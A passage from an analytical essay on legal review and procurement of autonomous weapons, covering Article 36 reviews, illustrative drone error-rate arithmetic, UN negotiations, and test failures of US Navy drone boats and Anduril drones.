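Because of trade secrecy, the lawyers see only the company's summary. A firm may have good reason to protect its training data, since a competitor could use it to copy the product. But without that data or the list of failed trials, an outsider can't tell whether the drone did well because it is good or because the tests resembled its training. Lawyers could still treat the missing data as a reason to refuse approval, or approve only the uses the evidence supports, but either choice requires a client willing to wait.

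Classification causes the most trouble when one country buys a weapon from another. A government's own reviewers can usually get clearance, but a foreign buyer may never see the seller's secret test reports. The British had trouble getting usable American data even for the Tornado inquiry, and a state considering an ordinary purchase has less leverage than they did.

Involving lawyers late also narrows what they can recommend. An extra trial in farmland is easy to budget for before the contract is signed, but once the factory has delivered the first batch, it means a delay and a new negotiation with the only supplier. By then the lawyers can do little more than restrict how troops use the drone.

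The company may also never have run the test the lawyers want, since a firm can lose more by finding a fault than by missing one, as in the example of the optional test. A reviewer can demand existing reports but can't get results from trials that nobody ran. Even a firm with nothing to hide may have tested only in the desert because its range is there.

A government can depend less on contractors' test data by testing software itself. In November 2025 Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares models against the Ministry of Defence's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This could give British lawyers figures that didn't come from the seller.

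### A drone tested in the desert

Suppose the maker tested the drone's classifier in the desert, where it recognized 95% of armored vehicles and mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for armored ones. The maker now offers the drone to a country of farms and villages. These numbers are invented.

Let d be the share of armored vehicles that the drone recognizes, f the share of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for armored ones, and r the number of civilian vehicles it meets for each armored one. If it attacks everything it classifies as armored, the share of its attacks that fall on civilian vehicles is

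fr / (d + fr).

| Setting | d | f | r | Attacks on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, as tested | 95% | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| Farmland, same error rates | 95% | 1% | 20 | 17% |
| Farmland, classifier confused by harvesters | 80% | 5% | 20 | 56% |

In the second row, the classifier works exactly as well as it did in the desert, and the drone attacks more civilians only because it encounters more of them. In the third row, the software also performs worse because the surroundings are unfamiliar, which is the problem engineers usually worry about. Every number in the maker's report may be true, but the report includes neither of these figures.

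A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if its users can't direct it at military targets. The desert tests suggest that this drone's users can do so in open desert with little traffic, so it probably isn't illegal everywhere. But Article 36 also covers use that would be illegal in *some* circumstances, and the lawyers have no evidence from farmland. They could approve the drone for desert use only, or demand local trials.

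Local trials would have to be large. Under the zero-failure rule, 59 encounters with civilian vehicles and no mistakes would rule out only values of f above 5%. If f were just under 5% and the drone still recognized 95% of armored vehicles, about half its attacks would hit civilian vehicles. Matching the desert result with five times as much civilian traffic would require f to be one-fifth as high, or 0.2%. Showing that would take about 1,500 encounters without a mistake, all independent and typical of the country.

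Even perfect knowledge of f wouldn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No treaty converts this rule into an acceptable error rate. The table counts an empty tractor and a full school bus as one mistake each, and destroying one tank may matter far more than destroying another. The commander must also do everything feasible to check the target, which may mean looking at the drone's video if there is time. The classifier's scores also don't show whether the drone would detect a tank crew trying to surrender.

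The review can still make the commander's job possible if the lawyers record the terrain, traffic and error rates they assumed, because the commander can then see when those assumptions no longer hold. An approval without this record does not show whether the review accounted for the harvesters.

### When an update reopens the review

The maker now retrains the classifier on pictures of farmland and sends an update. Under the ICRC's guide, states should review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. That can't sensibly include changes that don't affect any legal question, such as a new color for the battery warning. Retraining does affect legal questions, even if the company reports an improvement, because the new software may recognize harvesters correctly but be worse at telling an army truck from a civilian one.

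GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons, would have states review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon finds, selects and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a campaign that wants a treaty, urged delegates to delete "significant" because it invited permissive readings. This concern is reasonable because the company that wrote an update would often be the first to judge its significance. But without some threshold, lawyers would have to review even trivial changes, such as a new battery warning.

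A more practical rule would be to reopen the review when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The state would run every update against its hidden test data. The review would reopen if the error rates rose above those the lawyers relied on, or if the update added a new kind of target. It should also reopen when someone lowers the confidence the software needs before it attacks. This may only require changing one number, with no new code, but the weapon would then miss fewer tanks and hit more civilian vehicles.

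A rule about modifications would not cover moving the drones from desert to farmland, because the move doesn't modify them. A foreign buyer has to review the drone anyway, because the weapon is new to that country. An army that already owns the drone and sends it to a different war would rely on the conditions its lawyers wrote into the first review.

Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously over a cloud connection. Goussac and Boulanin point out that officials have traditionally assumed they were buying a finished product that they could test and certify. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defense technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products develop over weeks or months. If a legal office takes three months to review a version, troops could stop using it before the review is finished.

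### Secret, few and national

Critics of legal reviews have a strong case on transparency. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't check how many weapons the lawyers have rejected or whether a supplier has ever misled them. A company also gains no public credit for giving reviewers good data. States have secrets to protect, because a list of the conditions in which a drone fails would help an enemy. But they could still publish their methods, as Britain and Australia have, and perhaps the number of weapons they reviewed, restricted or refused.

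When the ICRC wrote its guide, it knew of only a handful of states with standing review procedures, although the protocol already bound well over a hundred. More states have adopted procedures since, but they may not have enough lawyers or engineers to carry them out. Ukraine, which is bound by Article 36, lets military units buy directly from its Brave1 program's online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. According to Goussac and Boulanin, products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. If each review took two working days, a figure invented for illustration, one lawyer would need about nine years to review the catalogue, without counting updates. Ukraine's urgent need for these weapons may justify a quick review, but a quick review may not be able to answer the questions about farmland.

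Austria raised the third complaint at a UN meeting in September 2026, where its delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Each state reviews its own weapons by its own standard, often while its forces are waiting for them. Russia took the opposite view at the same meeting, arguing that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

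Supporters of legal reviews reply that a review is the only legal check that applies to most new weapons before anyone uses them. Courts and war crimes investigators act after people have died. Treaties that ban a weapon outright apply earlier, but none covers autonomous weapons as a class, and Goussac and Boulanin found that international law contains few duties directly relevant to military procurement. This is a good reason to keep reviews and give reviewers better data, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the only available check can still be weak.

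Stop Killer Robots argues that simulations can indicate how simple, deterministic weapons will behave but can't reliably test more complex ones. If that is right, better access to the supplier's data wouldn't solve the problem, because the data wouldn't reliably show how a complex weapon will behave. A lawyer could refuse to approve a weapon whose effects nobody can predict, but the public can't see whether any lawyer has done so.

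### Reviews in the UN talks

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The group's December 2025 draft said states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to their existing legal obligations. It also encouraged them to share their practices, subject to national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information." Stop Killer Robots objected that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes reviews compulsory for the protocol's parties.

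By the last day of talks, September 4, 2026, the paragraph on reviews contained the word "must." Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, agreed to the paragraph on the understanding that it created no new duties and that each state would review weapons under its own obligations. Turkey also said, according to a UN transcript, that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A country buying Turkish drones might need some of that information for its own review.

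The group's December draft included a paragraph that mattered more to suppliers. It told states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, so a negative legal review would have had a consequence. The chair removed the paragraph and left the issue for possible later negotiations. He explained in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" and that "should" risked weakening existing law. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

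The adopted report may nevertheless widen the range of products that need review. It describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The chair stressed that capability counts, whatever the designers intended. The Pentagon's directive classifies a weapon by how it is intended to work, so a drone that could attack alone might be autonomous under the UN text but semi-autonomous under the directive.

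*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, examines what the new wording could mean for networks. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon, which would leave out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software that might feed an autonomous weapon could count as parts of it, and Article 36 might then require states to review them. Sari doubts that the wording settles whether delegates intended this broader scope, and the chair thought it meant the same as the old text. On the broader reading, a company that sells only targeting software would also have to prepare for legal review.

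The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked the mandate. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference created no new duty to review weapons and no right for a buyer's lawyers to see a supplier's data.

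## The US Navy's drone boats

Senior review and legal review both depend on test results, but the US Navy has repeatedly ordered uncrewed vessels when few results were available. It waited years longer than planned for a robot submarine. It then bought small drone boats so quickly that serious faults emerged when the factory was already producing dozens of boats a month.

### Orca

Orca is an extra-large robot submarine that Boeing builds for the Navy, mainly to lay mines. When GAO audited the program in 2022, Orca was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. GAO also found that the Navy had not required Boeing to prove it was ready to build the vehicles before work on them began. A buyer who skips that step discovers unfinished designs and unworkable processes during production, after committing to the order. Boeing delivered a first test vehicle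 in December 2023.

GAO reviewed the program again in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public summary of a secret audit. The Navy had set all of Orca's requirements at the start, as it would for a destroyer, and had done the same for a planned large surface drone. GAO linked this approach to long schedules and to vessels that were less relevant when delivered and hard to adapt to new needs.

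The Navy has since turned to another company for a second vehicle of this size. Fletcher (2026) reported in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* that the Navy picked Anduril in March 2026, after the company finished the longest demonstration yet of such a craft.

### Replicator's two years

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, within two years. The systems were supposed to offset China's advantage in numbers, and the program was also supposed to teach the Pentagon to buy faster. Hicks called its success a referendum on her leadership, according to *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025).

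According to *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insiders' history of Replicator by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, a weapon normally had to pass many offices, including testers, that could each block it but had little power to advance it. Replicator put these offices on the same calls. Matching systems to military needs usually takes one to two years, but Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement. The budget was about $1 billion over two years. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had won awards, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

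Hicks denied at the time that this was concurrency, saying "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done." But in September 2025, anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished, or only a concept, when the Pentagon selected them. They also said that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, had not rigorously tested drones and software before buying them. Some of the sources may have been defending rival programs.

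The same report contains the best evidence that the deadline affected quality, though the evidence concerns an aerial drone. The Army bought the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that had struggled in Ukraine and that Army intelligence analysts thought was vulnerable to jamming. Its maker, AeroVironment, had an improved version, but the Army chose not to use it for Replicator because switching would have caused delay.

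As far as outsiders can tell, Replicator missed its target. The exact goal is secret, but The Washington Times (2025) found that the military seemed to have only hundreds of systems by August 2025. A former DIU official said that thousands more were on contract when he left in June. Hicks and Sherman maintain that the program was on track when they left office in January 2025, but don't claim to know what happened next. The Washington Times' sources blamed slow contracting, immature products, California wildfires and a new administration that treated Replicator as a Biden project. Congress had also passed the 2024 budget six months late.

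Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, a budget of $1 billion allows an average of $500,000 per system. David Jeans of Reuters (2025) put the price of an American autonomous speedboat at up to a few million dollars, compared with nearly $250,000 for the mostly remote-controlled boats Ukraine uses. At $2 million each, 250 boats would consume half the budget. (The military services paid for much of the second batch themselves, so the real limit was somewhat looser.)

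These were the main suppliers in the boat tests of 2025:

| Supplier | Product | Known government money |
|---|---|---|
| BlackSea Technologies | GARC, a 16-foot boat | At least $160 million from the Navy |
| Saronic | Corsair, a rival boat | At least $20 million from prototype agreements |
| L3Harris | Software that controls boats | A contract worth nearly $20 million |
| Anduril | Lattice, competing control software | Not public for the boats |

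The GARC, short for Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, appears most often in the reports of problems. The Journal's sources said that the Pentagon had bought hundreds and that the boat was not designed for long, complex missions in the Pacific. They also said that Navy officers had pushed for it without clearly understanding its limits. If so, the Navy's enthusiasm contributed more to the sale than any deception by BlackSea.

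### The boats that stopped

In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, in The Daily Upside, reports that over a dozen boats rejected their instructions and automatically went into idle. The drifting boats endangered other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at nine the next morning.

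Four sailors then issued a warning in a routine follow-up report, which the Wall Street Journal's *"We Do Fail … a Lot"* quoted (Holliday et al., 2025). They complained of repeated security and safety violations and of "misguidances" by Anduril. They warned of an "extreme risk" to the forces involved, and of possible deaths, unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

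Anduril replied in a blog post. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's view that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. The company said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that reporters had picked a few failures out of thousands of tests a year.

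Much of Anduril's reply is reasonable. Going into idle is a sensible response for a single boat that receives an instruction it can't carry out, and an exercise is a better place to find the fault than a war. But the reply addresses the software, not the sailors' accusation that Anduril's representatives had misled them. The public can't judge that accusation because the published excerpts don't show what the representatives told the Navy.

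The thousands of tests are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If each boat independently had a 1% chance of stopping, the chance that 12 given boats would all stop in the same launch would be 0.01¹², or one in a trillion trillion. A shared cause is far more likely, such as the configuration the sailors complained about. The 30 launches were therefore not independent trials, and a thousand successful runs under other settings would reveal little about the fault. Anduril has not published a list of what its tests covered.

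### The capsized support boat

On June 18, 2025, the Navy's acting chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, visited BlackSea's factory in Baltimore to look at ways of improving the GARC program, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025). The Navy had recently announced plans to raise production. Five days after Kilby's visit, a drone boat under tow overturned a support boat in a California harbor and threw the support boat's captain into the water.

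Katrina Manson reconstructs the accident in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage the blog Isegoria (2026) reprinted. Support boats were towing GARCs out to sea to test control software from L3Harris and Anduril. The drones' engines were in neutral. Their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well clear of the harbor, but it came on in one boat running L3Harris software.

The software's rules required the drone to stay 80 meters from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat when it sped off. It surged, slowed and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The rule was meant to prevent collisions but probably made things worse, because the drone could not get clear of the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone, which then turned and headed toward him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear.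 A second captain steered his own boat between them, and a third pulled the man from the water. The incident lasted three minutes.

A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the drone a message that disabled the lock keeping it out of autonomy mode. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It would not say whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, or confirm that the boat was a GARC. BlackSea did not answer the same question. L3Harris told Manson that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control a mix of vessels from different manufacturers.

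Jeans's source described both human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review, and the drones received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode. These repairs support the source's account, since retraining the operator would have been enough if careless typing had been the whole problem. The system should not have allowed a single message from shore to start an engine a few meters from a man in a small boat.

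Manson adds that rival companies began sharing safety lessons after the accident. Before that, a firm that found a dangerous fault had little commercial reason to tell a competitor whose software ran on the same boats.

### The collision

A few weeks later, in July, the Navy held another test off California, meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from Saronic. Jeans, who obtained video of the crash, mentions no injuries. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

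Two protections failed here. The first boat should have kept moving or signaled to everything nearby that it had stopped, and the second should have avoided the obstacle regardless of why it was there. The public record doesn't show which company's software was steering the second boat, so it is impossible to divide the blame between the companies.

Two people told Jeans that DIU afterwards paused its contract with L3Harris indefinitely. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause or the cause of the accidents. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the safety of its product. If DIU acted because of the accidents, the pause was a penalty of up to $20 million for bad results, but the secrecy makes it less effective as a warning to other suppliers.

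In April, by contrast, the Navy office that buys drone boats had announced on LinkedIn that a test of the software controlling BlackSea's vessels was "a major step forward." Officials may have security reasons for publishing good results and declining to discuss bad ones, but the practice still gives Congress and the public too favorable a picture of the tests.

The failures at a third California event, in August, were less dramatic. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025) relays the Journal's report that a BlackSea boat's steering failed and it drifted away. The Journal's sources also said that software on several boats had misidentified objects or missed them. That fault matters most for weapons, since a boat that can't reliably identify objects can't safely choose a target. Some participants considered the exercise a success and the mishaps a normal part of taking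 risks.

The tests were dangerous even without live weapons on the boats. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The GARC's first live-fire exercise was in July 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*.

### What GAO blamed

GAO's auditors interviewed more than 200 Navy and Pentagon officials and visited the squadrons and research centers that test these vessels. They finished in March 2025, and GAO published the unclassified summary on June 15, 2026.

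They put most of the blame on the Navy's organization. Senior leaders had recognized for over a decade that the Navy needed a different structure for buying autonomous systems, but they kept leaving before they could put one in place. Drones also competed for money with submarines, aircraft carriers and other crewed ships, many of them high-priority programs, and little was left over. The Navy managed its drones by where they operated, in the air, on the surface or underwater, so no office was the obvious one to manage the sensors and control software that all of them needed.

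The auditors finished their work two months before the boats stopped in May, so their findings don't cover the accidents. Later events are consistent with the complaint about leadership. In the summer of 2025, the Navy fired Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the office that bought drone boats, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. The office was soon under review, and at a July meeting Deputy Defense Secretary Steven Feinberg questioned whether some of its boats were worth the money. DIU's director resigned in August, and the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command.

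Turnover could plausibly damage testing as well as budgets. The Journal's sources said the military had repeatedly changed the software on the GARCs and added complications. Each change makes part of the old test record obsolete, and a new manager has an incentive to prefer his own choice of software to his predecessor's.

A lack of funds for shared technology is a more convincing explanation than competition with crewed ships. Competition may account for how few drone boats the Navy had in 2023, but the GARC was not short of money by 2025, and in July of that year Congress approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels. In the capsizing, and probably in the other incidents, the weak point was the connection between one company's software and another company's boat. Nobody was clearly responsible for that connection, and GAO had found roughly the same problem with control systems in general.

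### Deadlines and suppliers

Schedule pressure explains some things that GAO's account leaves out. A public promise with a two-year deadline gave officials a reason to select unfinished products in December 2023 and to buy hundreds of boats before testing them hard. The Navy's organization didn't require either decision. Manson writes that pressure was building in June 2025, with less than two months left before the deadline.

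Hicks's distinction between Replicator and concurrency holds for the paperwork she was describing, since confirming a requirement in one call instead of three memos doesn't make a boat less safe. But it doesn't hold for the GARC, because BlackSea was building dozens a month while tests were still showing that a boat could capsize the vessel towing it.

Such faults cost less to correct on a small boat than on a fighter jet, because a finished boat can still get a new button and a software update. Some overlap between production and testing was therefore a defensible risk. Buying hundreds of boats that may be wrong for the Pacific was a worse risk, because an update can't turn a 16-foot boat into a long-range vessel.

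GAO wants the Navy to work as leading companies do, building a version, trying it with users and settling the requirements as results come in. It doesn't recommend slowing down, and this approach can be fast, but it rules out ordering in bulk before the first results. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Jeans that the Navy would need to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do.

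*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) warned at the start that the program would force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy. At the time, the Pentagon's AI mostly assisted people and did not act alone. Part of the trouble in 2025 was that the task was hard. People steer most of Ukraine's boats by radio, while the Navy wanted groups of boats that could operate without a driver.

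There is less evidence against the suppliers. The sailors' complaint about Anduril is the only direct accusation that a company misled the Navy. The contracts' payment terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a firm lost money when its boat failed. BlackSea had a large order to protect, while Saronic had only prototype agreements and stood to win a production contract. Both had reasons to want a showcase to go smoothly and little reason to ask for harder conditions.

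Splitting the work between companies may have mattered more than any firm's dishonesty. In the earlier hypothetical example, a firm ran the optional test only if it bore more than 20% of the loss from a missed fault. A single company that was responsible for the whole boat and bore 30% of the loss would run the test. If a boatbuilder and a software firm each bore 15%, neither would run it, because the one that paid would spend $4 million on average to avoid $3 million of its own losses. The Navy could solve this by paying one party to test the complete boat and take responsibility for the result, or by doing both itself.

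### Buying finished vessels

The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendations and reorganized in late 2025. The Maritime Executive, in *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring*, reports that one new office took over about 200 projects from 25 program offices. The Navy had tried something similar between 2015 and 2018, with two offices covering every kind of drone, and closed both within a few years. Some of the same people now run the new office. When GAO published its summary, it still listed all three of its recommendations to the Navy as open because it had not yet confirmed what the Navy had done.

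For its medium-sized drone ships, the new office uses what it calls a marketplace, in which developers must produce a working vessel without upfront research money from the Navy. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*, reported in September 2026 that three companies would build 30 vessels for around $40 million each, about $1.2 billion in total. A month later, one of the Navy's medium drone vessels left on its first deployment, according to Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*.

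This arrangement avoids the mistake GAO found with Orca, because a company that can't build the vessel has nothing to sell. It also makes the company pay to fix faults found before the sale. But the company would run out of money sooner than the Navy would, so it has a reason to stop testing once the vessel can pass the Navy's inspection. An inspection can easily check whether the vessel holds a course and avoids traffic. The Navy will learn before a war how the vessel behaves under jamming, or in a group of 30 with the same bad settings, only if it pays someone to test for this.

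## Anduril's drones and the Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The Navy's marketplace for drone ships resembles the way Anduril has promised to do business since Palmer Luckey founded it in 2017. Most defense contractors bid for a project and receive government money in advance. Anduril set out to develop its products before selling them, as Albergotti explains in *Anduril CEO* (2025). Anduril told a House committee that it was "spending our own money" to prepare for mass production.

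That money comes largely from investors who expect big contracts later. In May 2026 Anduril raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, double its valuation eleven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anduril raises $5bn at $61bn valuation, doubling in eleven months*. New Kerala's *Anduril Industries Raises $5B, Hits $61B Valuation in Series H* (2026) put the company's 2025 revenue at $2.2 billion, so investors valued it at about 28 times that year's sales. When announcing the round, chief executive Brian Schimpf cited contracts won with the Australian navy and the US Air Force. The Next Web also credited a Pentagon agreement signed in March, which could eventually reach $20 billion.

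### How investors change the reasons to test

In the earlier example of the optional test, a firm whose cost-plus contract repaid the test and the repairs would run the test if it bore more than 4% of the later losses. A company spending its own money would run it only if it bore more than 20%. On this count, Anduril has less reason to look for faults than a cost-plus contractor. But it also has nothing to sell until a product works well enough to convince a buyer, while a cost-plus contractor gets paid during development.

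Investors' reactions also affect whether a test is worth running. Suppose, again with an invented number, that news of a fault would take 0.1%, or $30m, off a $30 billion valuation whenever it came out. A private test still costs the firm $4m on average ($2m for the test and a 20% chance of losing $10m to repairs and delay), but it now prevents an average loss in valuation of 0.2 × $30m = $6m later, so the firm should run it even if it bears none of the harm to soldiers. A public test doesn't prevent that loss, because the news comes out anyway, so the firm should again run it only if it bears more than 20% of the later losses. If the owners expect to sell their shares before the fault would show up in the field, a public test costs them $2m + 0.2 × ($10m + $30m) = $10m on average and saves them nothing on the valuation, so they would run it only if they bore more than half of the later losses.

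A company like this therefore has a strong reason to test often in private, and a reason to keep the results private. Standard American procurement rules partly help it do so, because they give the government broad rights to technical data from development it funds but much narrower rights when the firm paid. Officials who buy a finished drone may see only the results of their own tests and any other data they negotiated for.

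Schimpf is considering a stock market listing, which would bring more scrutiny from analysts. It would probably not make much test data public, because listed companies only have to disclose what matters to their investors, and a single drone crash rarely matters to them.

### Crashes, a nail and a fire

Most of what the public knows about Anduril's failures comes from two press investigations published in November 2025. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* drew on an Air Force test summary and interviews with more than a dozen people. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* also covered the drone boats that stopped off California.

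| When and where | Product | What happened | Comparable trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Hohenfels, Germany | Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter | Spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers | Nearly 400 sorties by one brigade, which may not include the crash |
| August 2025, California | Fury, an uncrewed jet fighter | A nail damaged the engine during ground tests | Not public |
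| August 2025, Oregon | Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones | Crashed and started a fire | Not public |
| November 2025, Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | Altius, a drone for surveillance or attack | One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and another spiraled down in a separate test | Not public |

The Altius crashes are the most serious of these because the company had described the drone as battle-ready. The Air Force had released the first one from a plane to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance. On the same day, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. The timing looks bad, but such a contract takes months to prepare, and the people who signed it may not have known about that day's test. The purchase was also part of a contract for testing, training and support. Any changes to later orders would better show how the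 Pentagon responded to the crashes, but Reuters got no comment from the Pentagon.

For the Ghost X, the company said the cause was a rotor problem that it had fixed. An Army spokesman told Reuters that the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

The damaged engine is better evidence about Anduril's disclosure of problems than about the Fury itself, since the nail came from a test instrument that engineers had installed temporarily. Air Force leaders had expected the jet to fly before the end of the summer. When reporters asked in September why it hadn't, Luckey blamed the rigor of the Air Force's ground testing and having only one aircraft to test. He may well have been right about both, but the company did not disclose the engine damage, and the Journal reported it only in November. The Fury first flew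 on October 31, as Losey reported in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* (2025), about two months after its main competitor.

Luckey found the attention to the Oregon fire absurd. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) relays his reply that the fire burned 0.0002% of the test site, and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has over 200 fires a year with mature weapons. These are good reasons not to worry about the fire, but they don't explain why the Anvil crashed or show how often it does.

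### What Ukrainian users found

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, and Reuters' sources said the drones struggled against Russian jamming. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could throw the drones off course. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first. An updated model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023.

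About 100 Altius drones went to Ukraine in 2023. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost communications and could not hit their targets. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. That month Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to supply more of them. The British defense ministry later told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied.

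These accounts can all be true. The SBU and the navy use the drone against different targets, and Anduril may have improved it in between. The British ministry was also praising a purchase it had announced itself. The most informative number comes from Anduril, which said that jamming early in the war had left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15%, as Chomsky reports. At the midpoint of 12.5%, an army needs an average of eight drones for each hit. Neither Anduril nor Ukraine has published a hit rate for Altius, before or after any improvements, and the Ukrainian armed forces treat such information as secret.

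A wartime user such as the SBU sees within weeks whether a drone works, and can stop using it without waiting for a test report. A country that buys Altius in peacetime has no such experience. Taiwan had received 131 Altius drones by November 2025, and DroneXL (2026) reports that Schimpf's growth plan relies on selling Altius in large numbers to Taiwan and Ukraine.

### The case for failing often

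Anduril answered both investigations in an essay, saying that more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year and that failures are a deliberate part of the process. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because engineers who push a product until it breaks learn its limits and can extend them. Prior described the incidents Reuters had found as "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests.

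If each hard test has a 20% chance of exposing a fault, a firm that runs 100 of them will have about 20 failures, each a chance to fix something before a soldier depends on it. A rival that runs five will have about one. Anyone who ranks the two by counting embarrassing headlines will prefer the rival, and a military that punishes visible failures will end up with suppliers that avoid hard tests. Hart, who was writing a book with the chief technology officer of Palantir, argued in December 2025 that it is better to have an explosion on the test range than on the battlefield. She added that testing to failure had helped the United States build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and that the press of the time understood this.

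Anduril also argues for speed, quoting the view that an "85 percent solution" in troops' hands today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units, saw the Ghost fail and redesigned it in the time a conventional program might have spent writing requirements. Anduril says the Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare.

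Schimpf told Albergotti that established contractors were trying to knock Anduril down and would "fight dirty." Rivals do have a motive to leak bad news, but that motive is no reason to doubt the contents of a leaked Air Force test summary. Albergotti thought that if the worst criticism of Anduril was that its products sometimes fail in testing, the company was doing very well. Even Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter critical of Anduril's growth and incentives, agreed that test failures aren't disqualifying.

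The argument works best for products still in development. When Anduril posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing into the dirt, with the caption "developmental learnings," nobody had to wonder whether troops were relying on it. It works less well for Altius, which the company had been sending to a war for more than two years. A mature drone can still fail when someone tries a new way of launching it, and the Eglin tests may have been of that kind. The published reports don't settle this, nor do they give the cause of either crash. (The Altius problem that Anduril described in its reply, a launch tube that recoiled dangerously because of a software fault, appears to be a different one.)

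Whether the "85 percent solution" is useful also depends on which 15 percent is missing. A drone that falls a few hours short on endurance is still useful, but one that meets every requirement except resistance to jamming would have been close to useless over eastern Ukraine.

### What would settle the argument

Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had ended in failure, so the two crashes at Eglin are consistent with either a very reliable drone or a very unreliable one. The last column below gives the highest crash rate consistent with two crashes at 95% confidence, assuming independent launches.

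| Comparable launches | Crashes per launch | Worst rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 28% |
| 200 | 1% | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Prior offered a different number, more than 2,000 hours of flight in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Flight hours are a poor measure of how often a drone crashes after release. Some versions of Altius can fly for hours, so a few hundred long flights could account for the total, and only some of those would have started with a drop from an aircraft. Two crashes close together may also share a cause, as the drone boats' failures probably did.

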